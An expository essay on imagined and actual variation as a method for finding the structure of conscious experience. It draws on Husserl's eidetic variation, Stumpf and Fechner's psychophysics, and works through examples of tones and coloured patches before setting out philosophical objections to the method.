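# Imagined and actual variation of experience as a way to find its structure: how the method works and where it fails

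## What it means to vary an experience, and what one can hope to learn

Variation is a method for finding the structure of an experience by changing something about it, in imagination or in fact, and noting what else changes and what stays the same. Philosophers who follow Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) use it to look for what any experience of a given kind must have. Psychologists have used it since the nineteenth century, first to measure sensations and later also to map how similar they are.

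A listener hears a pianist play the A above middle C, then strike the same key harder, then play a higher key. Finally, a violinist plays the original A. The listener has had four experiences, where an experience is what it is like for a subject at a time, as the subject lives through it. The vibrating string is not part of the experience. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) defines an experience as the totality of a subject's impressions, feelings, thoughts and perceptions, so it includes the sound of the piano stool creaking and the listener's boredom as well as the note.

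An aspect is any feature of an experience. When we hear a note, the aspects include its pitch, loudness, timbre (whatever makes a violin sound different from a piano on the same note) and the direction the sound seems to come from. The felt likeness between a violin's A and a piano's A is also an aspect. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* uses this word because the features of an experience may not be strictly separable. For example, nobody can remove a note's loudness and keep its pitch. Philosophers also use the narrower term quale (plural qualia) for the felt quality of an experience or of a part of it, such as the redness of red.

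A variation is a change of one experience into another. The harder stroke changed the loudness but not the pitch, though it probably also made the piano sound a little brighter. Real variations often change more than one aspect at once. An invariant is what stays the same through a series of variations. In the listener's series, one note was higher, so no single pitch was invariant, but each of the four sounds had some pitch, some loudness and some timbre. The structure of experience consists of the relations among aspects: which ones require, resemble or contain others.

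A full description of a variation also has to record what turned into what. Suppose an A comes from the left loudspeaker and a C from the right, and then the two notes swap sides. A list of pitches would show no change. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, therefore treat a variation as a mapping from the aspects of one experience to the aspects of another. The mapping need not cover every aspect of either experience, because some aspects can disappear and new ones can appear.

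### Necessary features and relations

People use this method to address two questions that are easily confused. The first is what every experience of a given kind must have, such as whether anyone could hear a tone with no loudness or see a colour that took up no space. The second is how aspects of experience relate to one another, such as whether a violin's A is more like a viola's than like a flute's, and by how much.

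Husserl used the term essence, or eidos, for what a thing must have to be of a given kind. The search for an essence starts from a single example. *Eidetic Variation* (Belt, 2021) describes the procedure as freely varying the example's features in imagination and trying to grasp what stays the same throughout. The result is a claim that allows no exceptions. One genuine case of a tone without loudness would refute the claim that every tone has loudness, and no number of ordinary tones could prove it. A finding about relations, by contrast, can hold to a degree, differ from one listener to the next, and be wrong in one part while most of it remains correct.

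Both questions arise when one aspect of an experience requires another. In *Logical Investigations Volume 2*, Husserl divides the contents of experience into those that can stand alone in the imagination and those that cannot. One can keep imagining a horse's head while the rest of the horse and the whole background change or vanish, but one cannot imagine the colour of a patch without its extent. This dependence is less obvious than it looks, because colour and extent vary independently within wide limits, so that a patch of any shape can have any colour. Husserl takes his argument for the dependence from the psychologist Carl Stumpf. As a green patch shrinks, it never becomes less green, yet when its extent reaches nothing the green is gone too. If colour and extent were merely added together, it would be unintelligible that a change in size alone could eliminate the colour.

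As this example shows, two aspects of an experience may vary freely over the whole range tried, even though one requires the other. A study will reveal this dependence only if it pushes the variation to the limit.

"Colour requires extent" therefore answers both questions. "Orange is more like red than like blue" answers only the question about relations. Someone might add that a colour with different neighbours would not be orange, which would make the similarity a necessary feature of orange, but that further claim needs its own argument.

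### Imagined and actual variation

Kleiner and Ludwig list three sources of variations: imagination, external stimuli or interventions, and the natural course of events. An imagined variation takes place only in imagination. An actual variation is one that the subject lives through, whether a stimulus, an intervention, illness, training or chance causes it. Imagining a louder note is itself something the listener lives through, but the variation still counts as imagined because the listener does not live through hearing a louder note.

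Imagination allows the widest range of variations and needs no materials. In a passage from *Ideas* (1913) that *The Roots of the Existentialist Theory of Freedom in Husserl* quotes, Husserl says it makes no difference whether anyone has ever actually experienced the thing imagined. He compares this to geometry, where someone who draws figures or builds models is tied to them, while someone who imagines figures can go through endless new ones. A listener can likewise imagine a note that swells for an hour, or the sound of an instrument that nobody has built. But when someone fails to imagine something, the reason may be their own limits rather than the structure of the experience.

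An experimenter who uses stimuli or interventions can control the size of a change, repeat it, and present it to other people. None of this is possible with natural cases such as illness or injury, which also rarely change one aspect of experience at a time. But natural cases include experiences that nobody would have thought to imagine and that no laboratory could ethically induce. According to *The Roots of the Existentialist Theory of Freedom in Husserl*, the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty took examples from both clinical and experimental psychology and treated them as Husserl would have treated imagined ones, as instances of an invariant structure.

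Actual variation can show that an experience is possible. One person who sees a colour without extent is enough, provided the report is right. But it can't show that an experience is impossible, since people may simply not have had it yet. To claim that some feature of experience is necessary, one therefore has to go beyond the actual cases, which Husserl does through imagination.

### Why somebody has to judge

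If the experimenter turns up the amplifier very slightly, the meter may move while the listener hears no difference. The stimulus has changed but, so far as anyone can tell, the loudness in the experience has not. No instrument can establish by itself whether an aspect of the experience has changed. Even a brain scanner can't, because researchers learn which changes in brain activity go with which changes in experience by asking people, or by relying on behaviour as a substitute for asking.

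Introspection is attending to one's own current or just past experience in order to judge what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimal conditions for it. The process must aim at knowledge or judgments about mental states and not, at least directly, about things outside the mind; it must concern only one's own mind; and it must concern what is going on now or within a narrow window around now. Reading a meter fails the first condition, and remembering yesterday's concert fails the last. On most accounts, introspection produces a judgment or something like one, so it can be wrong.

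Even sensory measurement, the most numerical branch of the subject, rests on such judgments. Its founder, Fechner, held in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887) that all measurement depends on adding up magnitudes that somebody has judged equal. The judging is more obvious in imagined variation, because the person who imagines an altered note also has to decide whether it is still a note. Gutland (2018), in *Husserlian Phenomenology as a Kind of Introspection*, argues that Husserl's method is introspective. This seems right for the individual steps, since "The sound I am imagining still has a loudness" is a judgment about one's own present experience. But introspection alone cannot establish that every tone has a loudness, because that is a claim about all tones.

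These judgments rely on introspection, which nineteenth-century psychology used heavily. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, regards it as now mainly of historical interest, except for important work on psychophysics and perception. The best-known evidence against its reliability concerns causes. Nisbett and Wilson reported that shoppers who had chosen a pair of stockings partly because of its position in the display did not know this, and denied it when someone suggested it. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records that Nisbett and Wilson thought people could know their current sensations with near certainty, which is probably too generous. The contrast is still useful to an experimenter, who can ask whether the second note was louder but should avoid asking what made it seem so.

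Reports also carry very little information compared with the experiences they describe. A person who says "red" leaves out the shade and everything else in view. Kleiner (2024) describes this as limited channel capacity in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*. Kleiner hopes that a map of the relations among experiences would make up for it, much as a hiker with a map can work out a position from the angles between three landmarks.

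### Husserl, Fechner and two lines of descent

Husserl came to philosophy from mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, his 1883 doctorate was on the calculus of variations (a branch of mathematics, not an early form of his philosophical method), and Franz Brentano's lectures in Vienna prompted him to change subject. He later founded phenomenology, the study of experience as the subject lives through it and of how things appear in it. In the *Logical Investigations* of 1900–1901, he described the method as a "seeing" of essences, which Lohmar (2005) explains was supposed to distinguish phenomenology from empirical psychology. On Lohmar's account, the method begins with recognising what is the same in different things, which everybody can do. Husserl did not specify it as variation until his lectures of 1925, where he required that one vary the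 starting example in imagination without limit.

Those lectures contain Husserl's most comprehensive discussion of the method. Yoshimi (2003), in *Phenomenological Psychology*, points out that the relevant passages in *Experience and Judgment*, the posthumous 1939 book that readers often turn to, are edited versions of the same discussion. The two texts are therefore not independent statements of the method.

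The other line is older. Gustav Fechner, a physicist by training, wanted to know how the mental depends on the physical, but saw no direct way to measure the mental. According to Wozniak (1999), in *Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik*, on 22 October 1850 he had the idea of measuring the growth of a sensation by the relative growth in physical energy needed to produce it. He then worked for ten years on lifted weights, brightnesses and distances, and published the *Elemente der Psychophysik* in 1860. Some historians date the start of scientific psychology to that book.

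Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, starts from the principle that equal relative increases in a stimulus go with equal increases in sensation. Write *I* for the intensity of the stimulus and *S* for the magnitude of the sensation. For very small changes the principle becomes

d*S* = *k* · d*I* / *I*,

where *k* is a constant that depends on the units. Now let *I*₀ be the threshold, the intensity at which sensation begins, and set *S* to zero there. Adding up the small increases from the threshold gives

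*S* = *k* · log(*I* / *I*₀).

By this formula, raising a stimulus from ten to a hundred times the threshold adds as much sensation as raising it from a hundred to a thousand times the threshold.

Wozniak presents the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference in sensation that a person can report, as the unit of this scale. Dzhafarov and Colonius object that neither of Fechner's two derivations uses just noticeable differences, and that Fechner considered counting them only an approximation. The derivation above supports their objection, since it contains no such unit. On either reading, though, the scale depends on an assumption about which increases in sensation are equal, and we cannot get that assumption from a record of stimulus intensities.

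Fechner's formula places sensations along a single line. Later researchers wanted more dimensions, and Kleiner credits the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal with bringing quality spaces into the study of consciousness in the early 1990s. A quality space is a map in which each point represents a quality, and the closer two points are, the more similar their qualities.

The two lines were never wholly separate. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, was among Husserl's philosophy teachers in Leipzig. Carl Stumpf was a more important link between them, and his *Tone Psychology* deals with the same judgments as the opening example, that one tone is higher than another or that two are equally loud. Husserl worked under Stumpf in Halle, borrowed his argument about the shrinking patch, and dedicated the *Logical Investigations* to him. According to the Stanford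 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Stumpf*, Stumpf's institute in Berlin gave rise to Gestalt psychology.

### The order of the decisions

A researcher who wants to study the timbre of musical notes, for example, first has to decide whether to ask what every timbre must have or how timbres are related. The researcher then has to choose a range of experiences. Kleiner and Ludwig allow it to be everything the subject could possibly experience, or only what an experimenter can induce or a subject can reach by introspection, and they warn that different choices may allow different structures to be found. The researcher also has to list the aspects that count, because variation will reveal nothing about an aspect left off the list, such as brightness of tone.

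The source of the variations depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about necessity, a researcher would naturally start by imagining variations, then look for unusual or induced experiences that might break the supposed limit. For a claim about relations, the researcher will more likely play pairs of notes and collect judgments of how similar they are. In both cases, the researcher must decide before the first trial who will judge and exactly what they will judge.

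The remaining decisions come after the researcher has results. A computer can fit a mathematical space to almost any table of similarity judgments, so the researcher needs to test whether the space reflects the experience itself or only how it was described. The researcher then needs to find out whether other listeners have the same structure, and whether the same listener or another research group gets it again. Researchers should settle these points before using the structure as evidence for a theory of consciousness.

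## Varying an experience in imagination, step by step

To find out what every experience of some kind must have, a researcher can start with a single example and vary it in imagination. Husserl (1939), in *Erfahrung und Urteil*, the German original of *Experience and Judgment*, lists three main steps: run through a series of variants, let them overlap, and pick out what coincides. In practice, the researcher also chooses the example before these steps and states the result as a law after them.

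Husserl's earlier account was much less detailed. In *Ideen zu einer reinen Phänomenologie und phänomenologischen Philosophie* (1913), known in English as *Ideas*, he held that anyone who perceives or imagines an individual thing can turn from it to its essence. De Santis (2011), in *On husserlian eidetic variation and its duplicity*, objects that this is only a sudden change of attitude, which doesn't guarantee that the person has found an essence and not just generalised from the case at hand. Variation was meant to provide that guarantee. Husserl had already used the phrase "eidetic variation" in a 1912 manuscript, well before the 1925 lectures published as *Phenomenological Psychology*.

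### Choosing an example

The example can be something the researcher hears, sees or merely imagines. Husserl treats perceived and imagined examples as equally good, because the example serves only as a model to reshape. If it is a yellow house across the street, the researcher sets aside whether the house exists and treats it as just one possible house. Otherwise, the result might depend on which house happened to stand there.

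In principle any starting example will do, though the choice matters in practice. Someone who starts with a foghorn and someone who starts with a violin should both find what every tone must have, since each could have reached the other's variants by continuing to vary their own example.

The researcher has to decide whether to start from a whole thing or from one of its features. Husserl says that varying a feature leads only to other features. One can get from a particular red to red in general, and then to colour in general, but never to the coloured thing. Anyone who wants to know what a colour depends on should therefore start with something coloured.

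It also helps to start with an example such as a tone, whose essence, according to Husserl, we can easily grasp in full. He thinks we never finish grasping the essence of a physical thing, because we perceive only one side of it at a time. Physical things are also harder because how they look depends on who is looking. A researcher who imagines only perceivers with normal senses will get a result that assumes such perceivers, probably without noticing. Husserl therefore wants the researcher to vary the perceivers along with the thing.

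### Varying it freely

We can imagine the yellow house as blue, or with a slate roof instead of tiles. No house can be yellow all over and blue all over at once, so if we seemed to see both, we would have to give up one of the observations. We can keep both imagined versions because they need not fit together in one world.

In Husserl's variation, one lets go of the individual thing and imagines another in its place. This differs from watching a thing change, since a curtain that fades is the same curtain throughout. *Variation and Conflict* (De Santis, 2018) illustrates the difference with a red die. One can turn the die to see its other faces, or keep looking at the front and imagine what colour the other faces might be, but it remains the same die either way. One lets go of the individual only by imagining other dice, with different sizes, shapes and colours. De Santis argues that even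 this is not enough for Husserl's purpose, because every variant is still a die and may still belong to our actual world.

How far to vary depends on how general a result one wants. Someone looking for what every red must have will reject an imagined green, while someone looking for what every colour must have will keep it. A pen can be varied into any other useful object or, if it no longer has to be useful, into a stone, since both are material things. Husserl thinks this widening ends at the highest kinds, which he calls regions. "Material thing" is one of them, and no variation leads from one region into another.

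Alves (2013), in *Ontologia e epistemologia nas Ideen-I de Husserl e mais além*, therefore calls the variation "at will" but not arbitrary, because one has to know what one is looking for. On this view, the note C is not a variant of red for someone studying colour, but it could be one for someone studying sensory qualities in general. Husserl may be stricter, since he says that a colour can change only into another colour, never into a tone. Perhaps imagination can make changes that are impossible in reality, but he doesn't say so, and it would help a researcher to write down beforehand which of these changes will count as variations.

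### Leaving the series open

Husserl asks the person to produce each variant with the awareness that it could have been a different one, and that they could go on producing variants for as long as they liked. He calls this the consciousness of "and so on, at my pleasure", in the English translation that De Santis quotes. He doesn't ask the person to imagine every possible tone, which nobody could do.

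If I imagine twelve tones and find that each has a loudness, that supports a conclusion only about those twelve. I have a reason to speak of tones in general if I also see, while imagining them, that it makes no difference which tone comes next. According to Husserl, it then doesn't matter whether I continue for an hour or stop early.

The procedure relies heavily on the awareness of being able to go on. Alves describes the stopping point as the moment when one realises that the overlapping part will remain. One of the main objections to the procedure is that one can have that feeling too early.

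### Keeping the earlier variants in mind

If someone imagines a triangle turning into a square, then a circle, then a star, but forgets each figure as the next appears, they only ever have one figure in mind. To find what the figures share, they have to keep the earlier ones in mind together while they imagine each new one.

If they do, the variants overlap without further effort. Husserl calls this overlapping passive because we don't have to lay one variant over another deliberately, just as we don't have to work to notice that two faces are alike.

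The differences between variants are also useful, because two things can conflict only if they have something in common. A round patch and a square patch can conflict in shape only because each has a shape. So when two variants conflict, the next step is to ask in what respect they do, since this may be another invariant. De Santis takes such conflict to be the key to how the method works, and quotes a passage from Husserl's *Formal and Transcendental Logic* (1929) in which the essence comes to light through a "coincidence in conflict".

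In the last step, which is active, the person turns their attention from the variants to what has coincided in all of them. Husserl calls this "seeing" an essence, an expression that has earned him a good deal of ridicule. He thinks people can be directly aware of red in general on the basis of examples, instead of merely talking about it, although they can't see it with their eyes as they see a red tomato.

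### From what stays the same to a law

The investigator must then state the result so that others can examine it. In Husserl's own example, brightness belongs inseparably to colour as such. This law applies to anything that could count as a colour. Since every actual colour is also a possible one, every colour that anyone actually sees must have some brightness.

Some readers think variation is useful only for testing a law that has already been proposed. Rochus Sowa, whose view De Santis discusses, argues that it does this by trying to construct a possible case that the law forbids, and that it does not discover essences. De Santis replies that Husserl meant the method to do both. It makes sense for a researcher to vary first to find a candidate law, then write it down, for example as "every imaginable tone has a loudness", and then vary again in search of a tone that has none.

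### How this is meant to differ from generalising

We also form general ideas by comparing things we have come across. A person sees one red object, then another, and notices what they share. Husserl accepts this, but he denies that it yields an essence. Comparing two reds shows us what those two have in common. Even if a third and a hundredth share it too, we have learned only about the reds we have met. We expect the next one to fit, but further experience could prove us wrong.

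He says concepts such as "dog" and "tree" are of this sort. They stand for what is typical in our experience, and we have to let future experience fill them in. By the same reasoning, the sound of a violin is probably a poor subject for the method and "tone" a better one, because what counts as a violin depends on what instrument makers have done and will do.

Varying a tone in imagination differs from hearing many actual tones in how the person treats each one. A piano tuner treats the tones as facts, while someone imagining tones treats each as an arbitrary example that stands for any tone. The number of tones doesn't explain the difference, since the person may imagine fewer than the tuner hears in a morning. Husserl insists that the person must actually treat the examples as arbitrary while varying them, not just call them arbitrary in the conclusion.

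Even free variation is not enough to produce what Husserl calls a pure result, one that assumes nothing about what actually exists. Someone may imagine tones freely while assuming, without realizing it, that these are tones in this world, which people on Earth hear or could hear. The general idea they arrive at is then still tied to our world. Husserl thinks this tie is hard to notice because it is always there, so one has to become aware of it and deliberately set it aside.

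The tie could easily spoil a result. Humans can't hear tones above about 20,000 vibrations a second. A researcher who imagines only tones that humans can hear might conclude that there must be a highest pitch, when the limit comes from human ears.

Carta (2018), in *Wesen, Eidos and Normativity in Husserl's Phenomenology*, distinguishes two senses of "pure" in Husserl. An essence can be pure because it is fully general, or because the researcher has cut its ties to nature. The drawback, Carta notes, is that perfectly pure essences are "thin", with very few properties. This seems right, and it should temper expectations of the method. The more freely one varies an experience, the less stays the same, so a law that holds in every case one can imagine will usually be short.

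### Colour and extension

We start with a green square on a grey wall and treat it as merely possible. We can change the green to red, then blue, and still have a square. We can also keep the green and change the square to a disc, a star and a long thin strip. So far, colour and shape look independent of each other.

The next step is to hold the variants in mind together and compare them. The red patches share a colour but differ in shape. Patches can differ in shape only if each has a shape, and anything with a shape has some extent. Colour and extent are therefore the two invariants, since every patch we imagined had both.

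To test whether colour needs extent or merely occurs with it, as the colour of a patch occurs with the wall behind it, we have to try removing one and see what happens to the other. In Stumpf's example, a green patch shrinks until it has no extent, and the green disappears too, although nobody has changed the colour itself. Stumpf concluded in his 1873 book on the psychological origin of our idea of space that colour and extent are inseparable parts of a single content.

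Stumpf's conclusion concerned what we can have in mind. In the third of the *Logical Investigations*, Husserl used the same argument to draw a conclusion about what colour and extent are. He held that we cannot imagine colour without extent because of a law that a colour can exist only as the colour of something extended, and not merely because of an incapacity of ours. He called parts that depend on something else in this way "moments", as opposed to pieces, such as the horse's head, that we can imagine on their own.

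In what we see, extent seems to need colour in return. If we take away every colour from the patch, including white, black and grey, there is nothing left to see. But someone who runs a hand over a table in the dark feels an extended surface with no colour. So extent needs colour only in sight, and in touch it needs some other quality, such as smoothness or warmth. We would miss this if we varied only things that we see.

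The argument is weakest at the limit, where a patch shrinks to a point. A star can look like a reddish point, and if that point has no extent in the experience, it is a counterexample. A defender of the law can answer that even the smallest thing we see takes up some room, or we couldn't say where it was. But having a place and having a size are not obviously the same, and it is hard to tell by looking whether a very small patch has no size or only very little. Imagining a patch shrinking doesn't settle the question either, because I may never be sure that I have imagined the last step.

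### A heard tone

The tone is Husserl's first example in *Erfahrung und Urteil*, though he only sketches it there. A text of his from 1917–18, in *Texte zum niedersten Wesen gegenüber dem Art- und Gattungs-Allgemeinen* (ed. Fonfara, 2012), mentions features that can be varied, namely a tone's duration, loudness, timbre and pitch (in this case C).

The example here is a C played on a violin at medium loudness for two seconds. For each feature, we can try changing its value or removing it.

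| Feature | Changing it | Getting rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | C becomes D, or slides upwards: still a tone | A hiss, with no definite pitch: a sound, but not a tone |
| Loudness | The note swells or fades: still a tone | Silence: not a tone |
| Timbre | The violin becomes a piano, then a tuning fork: still a tone | Nothing that one can imagine |
| Duration | The note lasts a minute, or a tenth of a second: still a tone | Nothing to hear: not a tone |

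The resulting law is that every tone has some pitch, loudness, timbre and duration. No particular value of any of them is necessary. But the four rows of the table don't all support the law in the same way.

Loudness and duration can each fall to zero, so Stumpf's argument applies to them too. If we imagine the note getting gradually quieter, it remains a C on a violin for as long as we can hear it, but when its loudness reaches zero, its pitch and timbre disappear too. Husserl compared the two cases in the third Investigation, saying that the intensity of a tone is no more separable from its quality than the extent of a patch is from its colour.

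Timbre has no zero. One can imagine a tone becoming plainer and plainer, but even a tuning fork, which is about as plain as it gets, has a timbre. The only evidence that a tone must have timbre is that the attempt to imagine one without it fails. This evidence is weaker because there is no series of steps that somebody else could follow to the point where the tone disappears.

Whether pitch is necessary depends on what one set out to study. A hiss has loudness, timbre and duration but no definite pitch. It falls outside the series if the question was about tones, so pitch is necessary there, but a study of sounds has to include the hiss, and its law therefore cannot require pitch. In *Ideas*, Husserl moves between these two levels in one sentence, first naming the highest essence of a tone as "tone as such" and then correcting this to whatever is acoustic as such.

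The direction that the tone seems to come from isn't on the list, because a tone doesn't need a definite direction. We can change the direction, and a hum that seems to come from all around has no single one. It's harder to tell whether a tone could seem to be nowhere at all. Some people find this easy to imagine and others don't, so we should leave location out of the law and record the disagreement.

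### Feeding the imagination

People who try to imagine tones will mostly come up with tones like those they have heard. Husserl knew this, and in a passage of *Ideas* that De Santis quotes, he tells phenomenologists to exercise their imagination abundantly, but first to "fertilize" it with observations that are as rich and as good as possible. He also recommends history and, even more, art and above all poetry, because poets' inventions are more original and more detailed than what most of us could think up. He makes his best-known remark about the method in this context, that fiction is "the vital element of phenomenology", as *Edmund Husserl's Phenomenology* words it.

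Husserl would say that a variant's source doesn't matter as long as one then treats the variant as a mere possibility, so drawing on observations, which are facts, need not violate the demand for purity. A study of fear can use both a historian's account of a medieval pilgrim's fear and a novelist's invention of one, without relying on the fact that one was real and the other invented.

The tone shows why the advice is good. Most people asked to imagine ever shorter notes will imagine a C that remains a C until it vanishes. If they listen to real notes, they will find that a C lasting only a few thousandths of a second sounds like a click, with no clear pitch. This shows that pitch depends on duration, which few people would have discovered by imagination alone. It doesn't refute the law, because the click is no longer a tone.

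De Santis sees a danger in the same advice. If imagination must always draw on perception, the researcher may only ever describe the essences of things that somebody has already perceived. In *Ideas* Husserl allows that free imagination might arrive at entirely new kinds of sensory content, but he attributes this to "some psychological miracle or other". That seems fair for colours and tones, since most of us can recombine what we have sensed but cannot invent a new sense. To that extent, a law about all imaginable experience will reflect what we have already sensed.

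### The comparison with geometry

Husserl thought his readers already knew the method from school. In the 1925 lectures, in a passage that Alves translates, he says that everyone who has learned a little mathematics has carried out this kind of insight, but that nobody taught us to watch ourselves doing it. Alves conjectures, plausibly, that Husserl took the idea of an invariant from the mathematics around him. At Göttingen, where Husserl taught, Felix Klein, David Hilbert and Emmy Noether all worked on what stays the same when one transforms a figure, an equation or a physical system.

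Alves's example is a triangle with corners *A*, *B* and *C*. Keep the angle at *A* as it is, and lengthen the side *AB* by some amount *x*. Then lengthen *AC* by an amount *y* chosen so that the ratio of the two sides stays the same:

(*AB* + *x*) / (*AC* + *y*) = *AB* / *AC*, which gives *y* = *x* · *AC* / *AB*.

We now draw the third side. If the angle at *A* is a right angle and the two sides were originally 3 and 4 centimetres long, then when *x* = 3, *y* has to be 4, and the new sides are 6 and 8 centimetres. The area rises from 6 to 24 square centimetres, so area is not invariant, but the three angles do not change. With *x* = 4 or *x* = 100, the area changes again and the angles remain the same.

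Each of Husserl's steps has a counterpart here. The first triangle is an arbitrary example, and it doesn't matter whether anyone has drawn it. One chooses what to vary and what to hold fixed. One has to remember the earlier triangles to notice that the angles have not changed, but one doesn't need to go through every value of *x*.

The comparison with geometry begins to fail at the last of these. In geometry we can stop after two or three triangles because we can prove the rest. If two triangles have one angle in common and the sides around it are in the same ratio, their other angles must be equal too. We have no such theorem to show that the next tone we imagine will have a timbre. Tieszen (2005), in *Free Variation and the Intuition of Geometric Essences*, finds the best and clearest examples of the method in mathematics, and regrets that Husserl gave so few of them. Husserl preferred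 colours, sounds and acts of consciousness, whose essences he called inexact. According to a footnote in *Erfahrung und Urteil*, mathematical thinking differs from these cases in important respects because it works with idealised objects, so the analogy holds only in the most general terms. Alves says that inexact essences give us no clear criterion for when to stop, so everything depends on how rich a set of examples the researcher can imagine.

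## Judging an imagined result: circularity, habit and stopping too soon

Husserl never claimed that variation rules out mistakes. In *Critique of Theodor Elsenhans and August Messer*, a reply to two critics that his assistant Edith Stein drafted for him in 1917, Husserl and Stein (1987) state that no scientific knowledge is absolutely immune from error. They compare the phenomenologist with a mathematician who returns to a theorem months after proving it and relies on the remembered formula without going through the proof again. A phenomenologist who relies on the wording of an old result without returning to the examples can go wrong in the same way. A phenomenologist can also stop too early and take a feature as necessary when a few more variants would have changed it.

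More care would prevent these slips. Other critics doubt that even a careful variation can show that anything is necessary.

### A finite series of examples

Merleau-Ponty argued in 1947 that the knowledge of essences and induction are fundamentally the same kind of knowledge. Both depend on particular examples, though the experimenter varies actual cases and the phenomenologist varies imagined ones. The philosopher David Levin added in 1968 that everyone has to stop varying examples before covering the whole range. On this view, imagining thirty tones, each with a loudness, supports a claim about all tones no better than seeing thirty white swans supports a claim about all swans.

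David Kasmier replies that variation is not meant to cover a range, so leaving most of the range out is not a failure. For example, after a few moves a chess player can see that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one, because each diagonal step leads to a square of the same colour, and playing more games would add nothing.

Kasmier's reply works in chess because a few moves show why the colour never changes. The shrinking green patch comes close, because one can follow the change and notice the green disappear along with the extent. With timbre there were only failed attempts, so the comparison with the swans still holds. The reply therefore works for variations that show why a feature stays, but much less well when the feature merely keeps turning up.

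The reply doesn't address another of Levin's points. *Is it worth a strong defence of Husserl’s Method of Free Variation?* quotes a passage in which Levin says that variants that seem arbitrary may still follow an interest the person has never examined. This worry is reasonable. People who try to pick a random number between one and ten choose seven far more often than one time in ten, though the choice feels free to them. Similarly, somebody who is sure that any tone could have come next may still imagine only musical notes.

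### Knowing the essence beforehand

A researcher imagines shorter and shorter notes until one of them is a click. To decide whether the click belongs in the series, the researcher must already know what a tone is, which is what the series was supposed to show. When Husserl asked for comments on his *Cartesian Meditations* in 1931, his Polish pupil Roman Ingarden raised this kind of objection, replying that the procedure moves in a vicious circle (Gilicka, 2023, *Husserlowska wariacja imaginacyjna i problem jej wykonalności w kontekście rozważań Romana Ingardena*).

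The usual reply is that we start with a vague knowledge of the essence and end with a clear one. J. N. Mohanty held that variation makes explicit what we already know but cannot say. Lohmar's *Die phänomenologische Methode der Wesensschau und ihre Präzisierung als eidetische Variation* (2005) likewise treats the method as a refinement of an everyday ability. Linguists do something similar when they work out rules from speakers' judgments. English speakers say "a big red ball" and reject "a red big ball", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Nobody considers it circular to work out the rule from these judgments, even though the speakers must already have known it.

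This answers the charge that variation could never get started, but it also means we should expect less of the result. The linguist has learned something about English, and extending it to every possible language would take further argument. The sociologist and phenomenologist Alfred Schütz made a similar point about Husserl in 1959. In daily life we experience things as belonging to familiar types, and Schütz suspected that these types limit what we then imagine. If so, "Ideation can reveal nothing that was not preconstituted by the type", where "ideation" is Husserl's older word for seeing an essence. An essence would then differ from an everyday type only in degree.

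That goes somewhat too far, since working through examples can surprise people about their own concepts, as the adjective rule does. But vague knowledge doesn't settle every borderline case. Someone who uses the word "tone" competently may still not know whether a click with a faint pitch is one. The researcher then has to decide, and readers should be able to find out what the decision was.

### Habit and inherited concepts

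Husserl suspected that imagination is less free than it feels, so he warned of a hidden tie to the actual world. Spano (2023), in *Habits of Phantasy and the Possibility of A Priori Knowledge*, traces the problem to habits of imagination, which are passive tendencies that affect the possibilities a person then tries to vary. *Is it worth a strong defence of Husserl’s Method of Free Variation?* cites late manuscripts in which Husserl concedes that we can grasp an essence only as far as we can bring possible examples to mind. He also asks there what the world is for a child, a mad person or an animal, and remarks that nobody has properly posed or treated the problem of thinking oneself into such a position.

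Merleau-Ponty's later criticism, which Carta sets out, starts from the same difficulty. In *The Visible and the Invisible* he held that an essence is only as solid as our power to vary the thing. A perfectly pure essence would require a "total variation", which only a spectator with no hidden commitments could carry out, and none of us is such a spectator. He still thought essences describe how things are in the world we share, but denied that we have any right to extend them to every possible world. Jacques Derrida took a similar view, and complained that Husserl had treated a limit of our existence as a difficulty of method.

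Aldea (2016) gives a less gloomy answer in *Phenomenology as Critique*. Aldea agrees that variation depends on concepts with a history, and that those concepts affect which possibilities we can conceive, but proposes that phenomenologists investigate that history. An idea that was once new, often a scientific one, becomes so familiar that people no longer notice they are assuming it, and phenomenologists should try to make the assumption explicit again. Husserl recommended this in his last book, *The Crisis of European Sciences*, where he compared appeals to evidence without such reflection to "an appeal to an oracle".

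We can try the remedy on the four features of a tone from the previous section. The list of pitch, loudness, timbre and duration comes from musicians and acousticians, who usually define timbre as whatever difference remains between two notes when their pitch and loudness match. It is therefore unsurprising that nobody can imagine a tone without timbre, because however plain the tone becomes, we call whatever remains of its character "timbre". The law that every tone has a timbre then looks much less like a discovery about hearing.

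So Aldea's remedy can reveal real faults. But it can only reveal habits that have a history, and the people who study that history bring inherited concepts of their own. It doesn't help with limits that all humans have always shared, since nobody introduced them. Aldea does not claim that the inquiry can become fully free of culture and science. Researchers can correct each habit they find, but they can never be sure that none are left.

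### What a failure to imagine shows

Husserl and Stein tie possibility closely to imagination. A geometer's freedom to invent figures, they write, "reaches just as far as his intuition", because a possible figure is one that somebody could intuit. Their example of an impossible figure is an equilateral triangle with a right angle. (The English translation has "rectilinear", which must be a slip.)

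On flat paper, no equilateral triangle has a right angle, since each of its angles is 60 degrees. But if someone walks from the North Pole to the equator, turns 90 degrees, walks a quarter of the way round the earth along the equator, turns 90 degrees again and walks back to the pole, their path on a perfectly round earth has three equal sides and three right angles. Someone who had only imagined flat figures could easily have mistaken their failure to imagine such a triangle for a law about all triangles.

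A defender of the law will say that the sides of this path are curved, so it isn't a triangle. That saves the law by restricting what "triangle" may mean. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, thought that all of Husserl's supposed laws depended on the meanings of words in this way. Around 1930 he argued that statements such as "every tone has a pitch" follow from how we use the words and give no information about the world. Ludwig Wittgenstein took a similar view in his conversations with members of the Circle. He remarked that someone who had never left his room would still know that there is space beyond the walls, even if they were made of adamant. He counted this as part of the "syntax of space", not as something learned from experience.

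Husserl had an answer to this in the third of the *Logical Investigations*. There can be no king without subjects because "king" means somebody who has subjects. The meaning of "colour" doesn't include a relation to anything else, so if colour cannot exist without extent, the reason must lie in colour itself rather than in the meaning of the word.

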